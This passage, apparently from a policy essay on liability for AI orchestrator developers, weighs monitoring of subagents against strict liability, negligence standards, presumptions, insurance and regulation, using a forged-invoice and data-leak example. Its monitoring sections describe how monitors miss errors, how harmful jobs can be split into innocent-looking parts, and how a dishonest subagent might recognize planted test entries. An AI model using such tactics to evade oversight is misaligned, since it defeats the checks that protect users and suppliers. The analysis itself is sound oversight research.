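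Even a perfect investigator would not settle who was at fault, because researchers define the decisive error differently. Suppose the checker approves the forged invoice and the orchestrator, whose job includes comparing approvals with purchase orders, fails to do so. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the checker made the decisive error, because its error came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the orchestrator, because the system could still have recovered until the orchestrator missed its check. A developer that promises to verify its subagents' work would therefore look worse under Chen and colleagues' definition.

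Sometimes no single agent is to blame for a failure. Mert Cemri and colleagues sorted more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs into 14 types of failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) summarizes their work as showing that poor coordination and poor system design did as much harm as individual models' mistakes. For example, if the orchestrator never tells a checking subagent which currency to expect, replacing that subagent won't help.

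A developer can decide which suppliers to keep without being right about every failure. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods correctly identified the agent most often at fault across many runs of one system. A developer could drop a careless supplier on that kind of evidence, but a court deciding who should pay for a particular leak needs to be right about that leak.

### Noticing an error in time

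Attribution begins once a failure is known, but a live monitor has to detect that something is wrong, preferably before the money is paid out, and without stopping too many sound jobs.

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to monitor a run in progress and decide at each step whether to raise an alarm. On coding, math and research tasks, it raised a false alarm in 2.4% of the sound runs and identified the exact faulty step in 59.5% of the failed ones. It may have flagged more of the failures, since the 59.5% doesn't count alarms at the wrong step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general-purpose model, identified the exact step in 54.0% of the failed runs but raised false alarms in 43.2% of the sound ones.

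The small model had trained on other runs from the same collection, which probably helped it. It also did well on Who&When, which it had not seen, but that dataset contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. Many of the errors in the collection were planted, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* finds that a simple classifier does better on planted errors than on natural ones. A developer should expect a false-alarm rate above 2.4% in real use until its own tests show otherwise.

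Other results range from excellent to poor, depending on the task. In *AutoRAS* (2026), people labeled 100 runs on exam and math questions for nine types of failure, and four language models matched 95% to 97% of the labels. Reviewing all 100 runs cost $0.17 to $4.89. But if most of the labels were "no failure," a monitor could score nearly as well by never raising an alarm.

Zhao and colleagues tested detectors that use features such as a run's length and the links between its steps. On 660 customer-service runs, the best detector had only a 67% chance of ranking a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, even after the run had finished. Guessing would give 50%. An invoice checker's work is probably closer to customer service than to a math problem. However, a language model reading the record might do better than these detectors.

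### When does checking the invoices pay?

These figures give a rough idea of when a general-purpose monitor is worth its cost. Suppose one in 1,000 weekly batches of invoices contains a $40,000 forgery that the checker has approved, and that a timely alarm stops the payment.

In the longer runs that Zhang and colleagues studied in 2025, reading a run step by step took 87,720 tokens (fragments of text), or about 18 cents a batch at an assumed price of $2 per million tokens. Each alarm also takes a person's time. The experts who labeled Who&When spent about 84 hours on 184 failures, or 27 minutes per failure, so we assume that each alarm costs $20 to investigate.

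With the small monitor's error rates, checking 1,000 batches costs $180 in tokens and about $480 for 24 false alarms. The checks have a 59.5% chance of stopping the forgery. That chance is worth $23,800 on average, far more than the checks cost. Checking is still worth the cost with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's error rates, but false alarms then cost about $8,600.

Checking a batch is worthwhile when *p* × detection rate × loss exceeds the cost of the tokens and the alarms, where *p* is the chance that the batch contains a forgery. The table gives the break-even points, using the same token cost for both monitors.

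| Error rates | Cost per 1,000 sound batches | Break-even for a $40,000 forgery | Break-even for a $400 forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained monitor | $660 | 1 batch in 36,000 | 1 batch in 340 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $8,820 | 1 batch in 2,450 | 1 batch in 24 |

False alarms cost more than tokens in both rows, so cheaper models alone would do little to make monitoring worthwhile. Small payments are different, because the automated payments that Jin and colleagues counted averaged about five and a half cents, and nobody would spend 18 cents checking one.

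The developer can also avoid much of this expense. Ordinary software can compare an approved invoice with the purchase order at almost no cost, and it would catch any forgery that matches no order. The developer then needs a language model only for the cases the software can't decide.

The leak is harder to deal with. If the checker is a copy, the monitor can read its steps, and software can hold any message to an unknown server until the monitor approves it. If each job had a 1% chance of a $100,000 leak, a monitor that stopped 59.5% of leaks would prevent $595 of expected harm per job for well under a dollar. If another company runs the checker, the monitor may have almost no chance of detecting the leak, however many tokens it uses.

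### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the monitor can catch the forgeries the checker missed. Suppose the checker misses 10 forgeries out of 100 and the monitor catches 60% of forgeries. If the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the checker's, it catches about 6 of those 10. If the same 10 forgeries get past both, the monitor can still catch 60 of the 100 but add nothing, because the checker had already caught those 60. The developer should therefore test a monitor on forgeries that the checker has approved.

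Shared mistakes are most likely when the monitor and the subagent run on the same model. If text in a forged invoice misleads the subagent, it will probably mislead the monitor too. Zhao and colleagues warn that when the same model labels test data and then audits it, the model is checking its own output. They add that even models from different companies may agree because they share preferences.

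There is little direct evidence about how much this matters for monitoring subagents. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found the right step in 50.8% of the shorter Who&When runs, which came from agents built on GPT-4o. OpenAI's model therefore did no worse than Anthropic's at investigating agents built on another OpenAI model. But GPT-5.6 is very different from GPT-4o, so this result is little evidence of how well a model would monitor a copy of itself.

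An outside supplier's agent may still run on the same model as the monitor checking it, because many companies build their agents on the same few models. Tomašev and colleagues describe this reliance as a risk to the whole market, since one flaw could make many agents fail at once. A developer can choose a monitor from a different model provider if it knows which provider the supplier uses. Rules such as the comparison with purchase orders don't depend on any model's judgment.

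### Harm that no single step reveals

Some harms arise only from a combination of subtasks. Suppose one subagent summarizes the supplier database, which it is allowed to read, and includes the bank details. Another subagent then emails the summary to a mailing list it is allowed to use. A monitor that checked either subagent alone might see nothing wrong. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a malicious user can exploit this by dividing a harmful job into innocent-looking parts.

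The orchestrator is better placed than any subagent to notice a problem that arises only when two subagents' tasks are combined, because it assigned both. But if each subagent delegates further, the orchestrator may not see the combination either. Other patterns appear only across customers. If a supplier leaked one bank account from each of 500 companies, the leak would barely show in any one company's records, and the orchestrator's developer could find it only by pooling the records.

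Pooling those records would give thieves another place to steal suppliers' bank details, which a full log of the invoice job contains. Customers may not want the developer to combine their data with a competitor's. The checker's developer may also regard its methods as trade secrets, particularly if the orchestrator's developer sells an invoice checker too.

Tomašev and colleagues discuss cryptographic ways around this. With a zero-knowledge proof, the checker's developer could prove that it had run an agreed program correctly on the invoices without revealing the data or the intermediate steps. That would rule out skipped work or a switched program, but not poor judgment, since a model can run exactly as agreed and still approve a forgery. The proofs also take extra time and computing power. A simpler option is a trusted third party that reads the raw logs and reports only what the orchestrator's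 developer needs to know.

### Why people can't review everything

A person who spent 27 minutes on each batch would need about 460 hours to review 1,000 batches. For the longest runs, a reviewer may have to read more than 100 steps and revisit every website that an agent used. Even that much work would not give certainty, because the experts who labeled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers.

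If people review only the alarms, the work falls to about 11 hours per 1,000 batches at the small monitor's error rates. But if one batch in 1,000 contains a forgery, only about one alarm in 41 is real, or one in 800 at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's error rates. People who see that many false alarms tend to stop investigating them, and their review adds no safety if they approve everything. Tomašev and colleagues suggest asking for human approval only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, and requiring the person to give a reason.

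They also warn against putting people in the chain mainly to take the blame. A contract that requires the clerk to approve every payment could have this effect. The clerk would formally control hundreds of decisions that nobody could realistically examine, and the orchestrator's developer could point to the clerk's approval when one went wrong.

### What a developer can do that an employer can't

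Software is in some ways easier to supervise than people. After an incident, an employer has to piece together what an employee did, while the developer of a copy can search its complete logs.

The developer can also go back to the middle of a failed job, change one thing and run it again. When Chen and colleagues gave their AI investigator this ability, it found the right step in 33.3% of failures, up from 30.3%. Rerunning jobs many times can reveal more. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), researchers repeatedly restarted 47 failed coding runs from different points to find where each had gone wrong. The median decisive step came only 28% of the way through the run. In 40 of the runs, a clear sign of trouble appeared after the agent first edited the code, often early enough that someone could have stepped in.

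Testing is also cheap. A developer can test a subagent on 1,000 forged invoices by giving each one to a fresh copy that has no memory of the others, whereas an employee given that many would notice. Even at a dollar a run, the test would cost $1,000, a fortieth of the loss from one real forgery. If the subagent caught all 1,000, the developer could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.3% of forgeries like the ones in the test, though it might still miss new kinds.

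The same test works on an outside checker, even if the developer can't see its code or its reasoning. But the result applies only to the version tested, so the developer would have to keep testing for as long as it used the checker.

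## Which liability rule would be most likely to produce monitoring?

The rule most likely to produce monitoring would make an orchestrator's developer pay for harm a subagent causes unless the developer could prove it had monitored the subagent properly. It would also require records of every handoff. A developer can test an outside subagent cheaply, but this rule would give it a reason to pay for the test and act on the result. The rule would work best for suppliers that people choose in advance. If a supplier is unfamiliar, most rules strict enough to worry a developer would lead it to refuse the supplier's subagents.

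### Strict liability or a written standard

Under strict liability, a developer whose subagents are copies of its own model would tighten their permissions but keep few records that a victim could use. If the subagents came from suppliers it had chosen, the developer would compare approvals with purchase orders, demand indemnities and move some of the work in-house. It would reject most unfamiliar subagents, because it would be liable for all the harm they caused and keep little of the value. This assumes that victims need the developer's own records to trace a leak. If they don't, the developer would monitor for leaks as well as forgeries.

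A negligence rule could include a written standard. For invoice checkers, the law might require a monthly test with forged invoices, a block on unknown servers and a log of every record the subagent reads. Developers would then know what a court expects, unlike the banks near the Mexican border. Developers would probably meet the standard for copies and chosen suppliers but do no more.

The standard is more likely to produce effective monitoring if it measures how many planted forgeries the developer's checks catch, because the developer then has to run checks that work. If it requires only a risk assessment and a signed policy, the developer will supply those documents without necessarily monitoring the subagents.

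Even a good standard would discourage developers from hiring unfamiliar suppliers. Testing a supplier with 1,000 forged invoices at a dollar each costs $1,000, which adds only $1 to the cost of each job if the supplier does 1,000 jobs. If the supplier is hired once, the full $1,000 falls on a single job, and the developer in the earlier example keeps only $240 from a job. Developers could still use unfamiliar suppliers if they shared test results.

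Composite liability, under which the developer always pays but pays less if it did its duty, should lead the developer to monitor both copies and chosen suppliers. Because it also pays for harm that monitoring fails to prevent, it would bring some work in-house and refuse to use most strangers. These effects depend on whether courts can estimate how much harm goes untraced and whether the developer can pay the higher damages. Arlen and Kraakman, the rule's main advocates, concluded that the US sentencing guidelines for companies, a composite scheme dating from 1991, did not give firms adequate reasons to monitor, investigate and report.

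### A presumption against the orchestrator's developer

Srinivasan suggests the presumption of primary responsibility for cases where several companies' agents combine without direct human authorization, and lists joint and several liability and proportional fault as alternatives. She does not specify what evidence would rebut the presumption, though this would largely determine what developers do.

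Suppose the developer can rebut the presumption by proving that the checker leaked the bank details. Full monitoring costs $200 a job and halves the 1% chance of a $100,000 leak, as before. Keeping only logs costs $20 a job and prevents no leaks. Either option raises the share of leaks that the suppliers can trace from 30% to 90%, and lets the developer prove that the checker was responsible for four out of five traced leaks.

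The developer expects to pay $300 a job if it keeps no records. Monitoring would lower its total cost to $290, but keeping logs without monitoring would lower it to $200, so it keeps logs and does not monitor. The suppliers can then sue only the checker's developer, which has $5,000.

If only proof of proper monitoring rebuts the presumption, the developer still expects to pay $300 without records. Keeping only logs would now cost it $920, because logs help the suppliers trace leaks but do not prove that the developer took care. Monitoring costs $200 and removes the liability, so the developer monitors.

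This second version works better than ordinary negligence when evidence is scarce because, under the presumption, missing records count against the developer. Under ordinary negligence, the suppliers would have to prove carelessness. If they could do so in only half the cases they traced, a developer without records would expect to pay $150 and would save money by not monitoring.

The presumption would change little when the subagents are copies of the orchestrator, since one company built every agent. When the subagents come from chosen suppliers, a person authorized the combination, so a legislature would have to extend the presumption beyond the cases Srinivasan describes. Otherwise a developer could avoid the presumption by getting the clerk to click on a supplier's name.

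### Accept the liability, or stop and ask

Tomašev and colleagues propose a "liability firebreak" for long delegation chains, where nobody can expect the user to check the fourth or fifth agent. At set points in the chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down, which amounts to insuring the user, or halt and ask the user for new authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as payments. Since software can't pay damages, a company would have to take on the liability that each agent accepts.

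The proposal builds on contracts. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A holds B responsible for C's mistakes, and B then tries to recover the loss from C. This could protect the furniture maker, which has a contract with the orchestrator's developer. It would not protect the suppliers unless a statute extended the accepted liability to parties outside the contract.

Suppose again that one batch of invoices in 1,000 contains a $40,000 forgery that the checker has approved. The expected loss is $40 a batch. If the developer used the small trained monitor described earlier, accepting the liability would cost it about $17 a batch, including losses from forgeries the monitor still missed. The developer could charge the furniture maker $20 a batch for this, and the furniture maker would be better off.

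But asking the clerk takes the developer almost no effort. If her approval moves the loss to the furniture maker, a developer whose customers rarely think about forgery will ask every time, and she will soon approve everything, as Tomašev and colleagues themselves warn. The firebreak would then lead the developer to avoid liability instead of monitoring subagents.

The outcome therefore depends on whether an uninformed approval counts. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if a developer's design prevents users from seeing what subagents do, a user's failure to step in should not excuse the developer. By the same reasoning, the clerk's approval should shift the loss only if the screen showed her what she needed to judge the payment, such as the invoice beside the purchase order. Developers would then probably accept liability for suppliers they had chosen and monitor them, since constant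 requests for approval would annoy customers. They would ask more often before using an unfamiliar supplier.

The table summarizes the predictions. It assumes that only proof of proper monitoring rebuts the presumption and that the presumption covers chosen suppliers.

| Rule | Copies | Chosen suppliers | Strangers | What the prediction depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Tight permissions, few records | Monitoring of visible harms, some work moved in-house | Exclusion | Whether victims can trace harm without the developer's records |
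| Negligence with a written standard | Monitoring up to the standard | Monitoring, or paper compliance if the standard asks for documents | Exclusion, unless developers share tests | Whether the standard measures what the checks catch |
| Composite liability | Monitoring | Monitoring, some work moved in-house | Exclusion | Whether courts can estimate untraced harm and the developer can pay |
| Presumption of responsibility | Little change | Monitoring | Exclusion, or avoidance through a click | What evidence rebuts the presumption |
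| Liability firebreak | Little change | Monitoring, if the developer accepts liability | Avoidance, by asking the user | Whether an uninformed approval shifts the loss |

### Several companies that could have stopped the leak

The orchestrator's developer is rarely the only company in a position to prevent harm. Most theories of gatekeeper liability assume one gatekeeper, or several that could each prevent the wrongdoing alone. In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch studies lawyers, bankers and accountants who work on the same deal and depend on one another to detect fraud. He compares them to joint wrongdoers and recommends reforms that would compel them to cooperate.

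Detecting the leak could easily require cooperation. The orchestrator's developer might see that the checker read 3,000 suppliers' details to approve 12 invoices. The company hosting the checker's server might see a large transfer to an unfamiliar address. Either observation could have an innocent explanation on its own. In a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Tuch points out that gatekeepers may not suspect anything until they pool what they know, and he would encourage them to share it.

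If damages are divided equally, it could be that nobody monitors. Suppose the orchestrator's developer, the checker's developer and the hosting company each pay a third of any loss, and every leak is traceable. Monitoring costs $200 and prevents $500 of expected harm, but the company that does it saves only $167. Unless the three agree to split the cost, none of them will monitor. A better rule would give each company its own duty and divide the damages among those that failed to meet theirs. A company that skipped its duty would then pay for the whole loss if the others had met theirs.

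A right of recourse lets the orchestrator developer recover what it paid from the developer whose subagent caused the harm. This gives the company best able to fix the subagent a reason to do so. It also weakens the orchestrator developer's own reason to monitor, but only to the extent that the subagent developer can pay. If the orchestrator developer pays $100,000 in damages and the subagent developer has only $5,000, the orchestrator developer still loses $95,000.

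To make recourse worth more, Tomašev and colleagues would have the subagent's side place a bond in escrow before starting work. The job would count as successful unless the delegator challenged it within a set period and posted a matching bond. If software could not settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents would decide who got the money. This could work for a forged invoice that someone notices within weeks, but a leak that surfaces after the period ends would only lower the subagent's reputation score.

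### Capping what the developer can lose

British payment firms monitored more when they faced predictable losses, which suggests capping an orchestrator developer's liability. After the Enron scandal, two law professors, John Coffee and Frank Partnoy, debated how to cap auditors' liability. Both wanted auditors to pay for clients' fraud even when the auditors had not been careless, up to a limit that would keep them from being ruined.

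In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, Partnoy (2001) proposed that each auditor agree with its client to pay a percentage of the client's damages and publish that percentage, with a minimum set by law. Coffee preferred to limit the auditor's liability based on its revenue from the client, for example to ten times the highest recent annual amount. He doubted that the four remaining big audit firms would compete to offer more than the minimum percentage. He also thought that managers might prefer an auditor with little at stake, because they could more easily talk it into risky accounting.

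*Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) replied that revenue has little to do with harm. Under a revenue limit, an auditor would take too little care over a huge fraud at a client that paid low fees, and would find it harder to charge risky clients more because a higher fee would increase its liability. Partnoy thought the two methods could produce similar payments on average. The average audit fee in one survey was $1.3 million, so ten times the fee would be $13 million, while average settlements were roughly $15 million to $25 million.

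Both methods can fail to produce monitoring if the number is set wrong. In the leak example, with every leak traced, monitoring pays for itself only if the developer bears more than 40% of the harm. Partnoy used 5% as an illustration for auditors, whose clients' losses could run into billions. At 5%, monitoring would cost the orchestrator's developer $200 a job and save it $25 in liability.

The furniture maker pays $6,000 a year, so a cap of ten times revenue would be $60,000. Monitoring would then save the developer $300 a job, which is enough to justify it. But if a customer with an equally sensitive database paid only $1,200 a year, the cap would be $12,000 and monitoring would save $60 a job. If the orchestrator were free, the cap would be zero. A cap based on the number and sensitivity of the records a subagent can read would match the possible harm more closely.

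### Records that a developer can't choose to skip

Strict liability discourages monitoring when monitoring creates the evidence that victims need. A legislature can remove that effect by requiring that the evidence be recorded whether or not anyone monitors. Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced.

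Suppose these records let the suppliers trace 90% of leaks whether or not the developer monitors. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $900 a job in damages if it doesn't monitor. If it does, it expects to pay $450 in damages and $200 for monitoring, or $650 in total. It therefore monitors. Without the logging rule, it would have saved $350 by not monitoring.

If monitoring adds nothing to what the records reveal, the developer will monitor as long as victims can trace more than 40% of leaks. Handoff records might let victims trace some leaks, but they would show only that the checker received the suppliers' details, not where it sent them. If five subagents had received the same details, victims could not tell from the records which one leaked them.

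Srinivasan adds that even perfect logs are useless if nobody can connect an agent to a company, so she would also require a verifiable identity for each agent. The US standards agency NIST made agent identity a research priority in February 2026. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) also makes traceability a condition for letting groups of agents take consequential actions, because no single agent may be fully responsible for the result. It suggests a parallel with company law, which holds a firm liable as one entity without first working out each employee's share of the responsibility.

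A developer could still break the rule by keeping no records, but an inspector can discover this before any harm occurs. That makes a logging duty easier to enforce than a duty to monitor well.

### Safe harbors and how they decay

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it takes specified steps. Companies like the certainty, and a well-designed safe harbor could reward developers for reporting bad subagents. The difficulty is deciding how far the protection should extend.

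Tuch's post examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, inspired by money-laundering rules. Gatekeepers would have to report any suspicion of wrongdoing to a regulator, and those that did so in good faith would gain immunity. If courts read the immunity narrowly, a report could count against the gatekeeper by showing that it had seen warning signs and should have investigated further. If they read it broadly, the gatekeeper would have less reason to investigate after reporting. Tuch supports the proposal despite this difficulty.

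An orchestrator developer with broad immunity could report every supplier that looked slightly odd and keep using them all. Some US banks file suspicious activity reports mainly to satisfy examiners. A safer rule would bar anyone from using a report as evidence of the developer's carelessness, but leave the developer liable for harm that continued after it had reason to act.

Safe harbors based on a list of precautions tend to become less effective over time. The items may be good signs of care when a legislature writes the list, but once they bring legal protection, companies look for the least they can do to satisfy each one. The list also goes out of date as the software changes. A safe harbor for orchestrators would stay effective longer if it depended on a recent test result and expired whenever a supplier changed its model.

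### Repeat checks and appeals

Someone other than the developer has to confirm those test results. The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to do this. It assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements without warning. A regulator could collect a small levy from orchestrator developers and use it to hire testers, who would slip forged invoices into ordinary work.

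Testers could also look for leaks by adding invented suppliers to the database and giving each subagent a version with different bank account numbers for those suppliers. If a criminal later tried to use one of the accounts, the testers would know which subagent had leaked it, even if its developer never let anyone inspect its servers. This would miss leaks that nobody exploits, and a dishonest subagent might learn to recognize the invented entries.

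Repeat checks could also protect subagents that a developer wrongly excludes. A rejected vendor could have the right to learn why and to request an independent test, for a fee refunded if it passed. Careful vendors would have good reason to apply, while careless ones would expect to fail and lose the fee. If the vendor passed, the developer would have to reconsider it but would get some protection from liability for relying on the result. Without that protection, the developer would have the same reason to refuse as before.

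A right to appeal would suit vendors that want a place on a developer's approved list. It would not help an unfamiliar subagent that an orchestrator rejects mid-task, because the task would be over long before anyone heard the appeal. Vendors might also rarely use the right, since few YouTube uploaders dispute copyright claims.

### Do insurers monitor, or only pay?

Liability would lead many developers to buy insurance. A developer whose insurer pays for every leak has less reason to prevent one, a problem economists call moral hazard. But the insurer then has its own reason to prevent leaks, and it may know more about them than any one developer.

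*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) asks when insurers' efforts outweigh moral hazard. Those efforts can include leaving part of each loss with the customer, basing premiums on the customer's individual risk, monitoring the customer, requiring certain precautions and refusing to pay if the customer breaks the policy's terms. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research. He finds insurers least useful for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's buyers, because market pressure already encourages care there. The forged invoice fits that description better than the leak does.

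Whether insurance leads developers to monitor depends on how the insurer sets its premium. Suppose an insurer covers the full $100,000 cost of a leak and every leak is traceable. If it charges $1,000 a job without monitoring and $500 with it, the developer will spend $200 on monitoring to save $500. If the insurer can't tell who monitors, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the developer has no financial reason to monitor.

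*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurance mostly resembled the second case. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed how companies had set up their defenses. More accurate checks risked annoying customers and losing them to competitors. Premiums therefore depended mostly on a company's revenue and industry. After an attack, the lawyers whom insurers supplied sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case the record came up in court. Insurers then lacked the evidence they needed to learn which safeguards worked.

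Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* takes a more favorable view, crediting nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which measures work best. The two accounts are compatible. Insurers seem able to spread a simple precaution that a customer either has or lacks, much as the card networks spread chip terminals, but they have more trouble judging how well a customer does something complicated.

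AI agents might be easier to observe, since an insurer's software can monitor them as they work. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) describes a San Francisco start-up that lists all of a client's agents, checks each decision against the client's rules and blocks decisions that break them. Harbor reassesses an agent's risk whenever its model, tools or data change, and insures the remaining risk. This is much closer to monitoring than a questionnaire is, but the description comes from the company, and there is no loss record yet to show whether it works.

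Insurers could also use handoff records to set premiums. Yao suggests lower premiums for systems with good safeguards and surcharges for those that let agents drift without limits. A law requiring these records would therefore help insurers as well as victims.

### AI exclusions and new policies

Many insurers are instead preparing to stop covering AI. Older business policies covered AI losses by default because they did not mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest one removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined widely enough to include most software that produces text or code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

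CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of these filings. In July, ISO's parent company confirmed it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents. Insurers that file for an exclusion don't have to use it, but a lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expects many to use theirs soon. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

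The January exclusions would hardly affect the invoice example, because they concern bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. A forged payment is a financial loss, which cyber or professional insurance would be more likely to cover. Those policies have gaps too. CSIS notes that a cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover a rogue agent's actions.

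Specialist insurers are filling part of the gap. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million of cover and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Munich Re agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the model does worse. In November, Cowbell launched a policy for small firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). An earlier product from AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use someone else's service, so a developer whose orchestrator runs on a rented model might not qualify.

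If developers lost their insurance, a large one would have a stronger reason to monitor because it would have to pay for leaks itself. A small one would be unable to pay, so liability would affect it less than before.

### Requiring a minimum amount of insurance

A legislature could require orchestrator developers, subagent developers or both to carry insurance, as Texas required drillers to insure against damage they could not afford to pay for. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes compulsory insurance for every agent, with premiums based on reputation, safety certificates and past performance. After paying a victim, the insurer could recover the money from the agent's owner, its auditor or a deposit made on the agent's behalf.

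Compulsory insurance would not work without liability. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argue that insurance alone is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they cause. If the suppliers had no legal claim over the leak, an insurer would owe nothing and have no reason to monitor the checker.

Trout warns against a broad, shallow insurance mandate and prefers a narrow one for catastrophic risks, ideally served by a single specialist insurer that the AI companies own together. He would not let a company meet the mandate through a "pure captive," an insurer that it owns and that covers only its own risks. His argument is about a few very large AI developers, so it supports insuring thousands of small subagent vendors less strongly. But a vendor could also set up a captive to avoid outside scrutiny, so the ban on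 pure captives makes sense for vendors too.

More liability may also make people pay for insurance twice. Geistfeld observes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that a company's liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's own insurance already covers, and that customers pay for this through higher prices. He argues that strict liability could therefore leave people worse off than negligence, even if it made AI somewhat safer. The objection is strongest for physical injuries, where health insurance is common. It matters less for the leak if the furniture maker's suppliers have no insurance of their own.

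### Direct regulation, or liability for subagent developers

A government could order developers to monitor instead of relying on liability. Van Loo finds that in areas such as consumer protection, employment and the environment, US law already requires large companies to police the third parties they work with. Tomašev and colleagues want mandatory checks for certain tasks, including financial transactions and the handling of health data, because agents competing on speed and price would otherwise skip them. A rule requiring software to match every payment over $10,000 to a purchase order would stop many forgeries, and a regulator could enforce it without waiting for a loss.

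Direct rules work even when victims can't trace the harm or the developer can't pay damages. They also avoid a problem with liability, which leads companies to exclude good partners when they must pay for all of the harm but get only part of the value. But the regulator has to know which precautions work. It's reasonable to expect that for a purchase-order match, but harder for detecting a leak inside another company's system.

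Reporting rules could supply some of that knowledge. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer California's SB 53, which focuses on transparency, to an earlier bill that relied more on liability. They think regulators wasted two decades waiting for cyber insurers to collect data on attacks. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modeled on the system aviation workers use to report safety problems. An orchestrator developer could learn from such a database that a supplier had leaked other companies' data, which the developer's own records would not show.

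Some useful work will not happen under any liability rule, because everyone benefits from it and no single company can charge for it. A post published by the Institute for Law & AI makes this point about safety research, even though its author wants liability at the center of AI governance. A shared set of forged invoices for testing subagents has the same problem. Public money or an industry levy could pay for it.

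The other alternative is to hold the subagent's developer liable, since it can fix the checker directly. Herbosch thinks ordinary tort law needs only modest changes to do this. He would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which US law generally makes producers strictly liable. If the checker missed the $40,000 forgery because its developer had trained it on too few forged invoices, the developer would be liable without further proof of carelessness. The furniture maker would still need a way around the usual limits on claims for financial loss.

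For an established supplier that can pay, this is probably better than making the orchestrator developer liable. It fails for suppliers that are poor, anonymous or out of reach.

A legislature could combine the two by making subagent developers liable and requiring them to carry insurance. The orchestrator developer would be liable for a subagent's harm only if it used a subagent without an identifiable, insured developer or failed in its own duties, such as limiting access to the supplier database. It could then use unfamiliar subagents after a quick automatic check of their insurance, so fewer of them would lose work. But the orchestrator developer would have less reason to monitor subagents, and most of the monitoring would fall to insurers. If insurers went back to questionnaires, the insurance requirement would add paperwork without effective monitoring.
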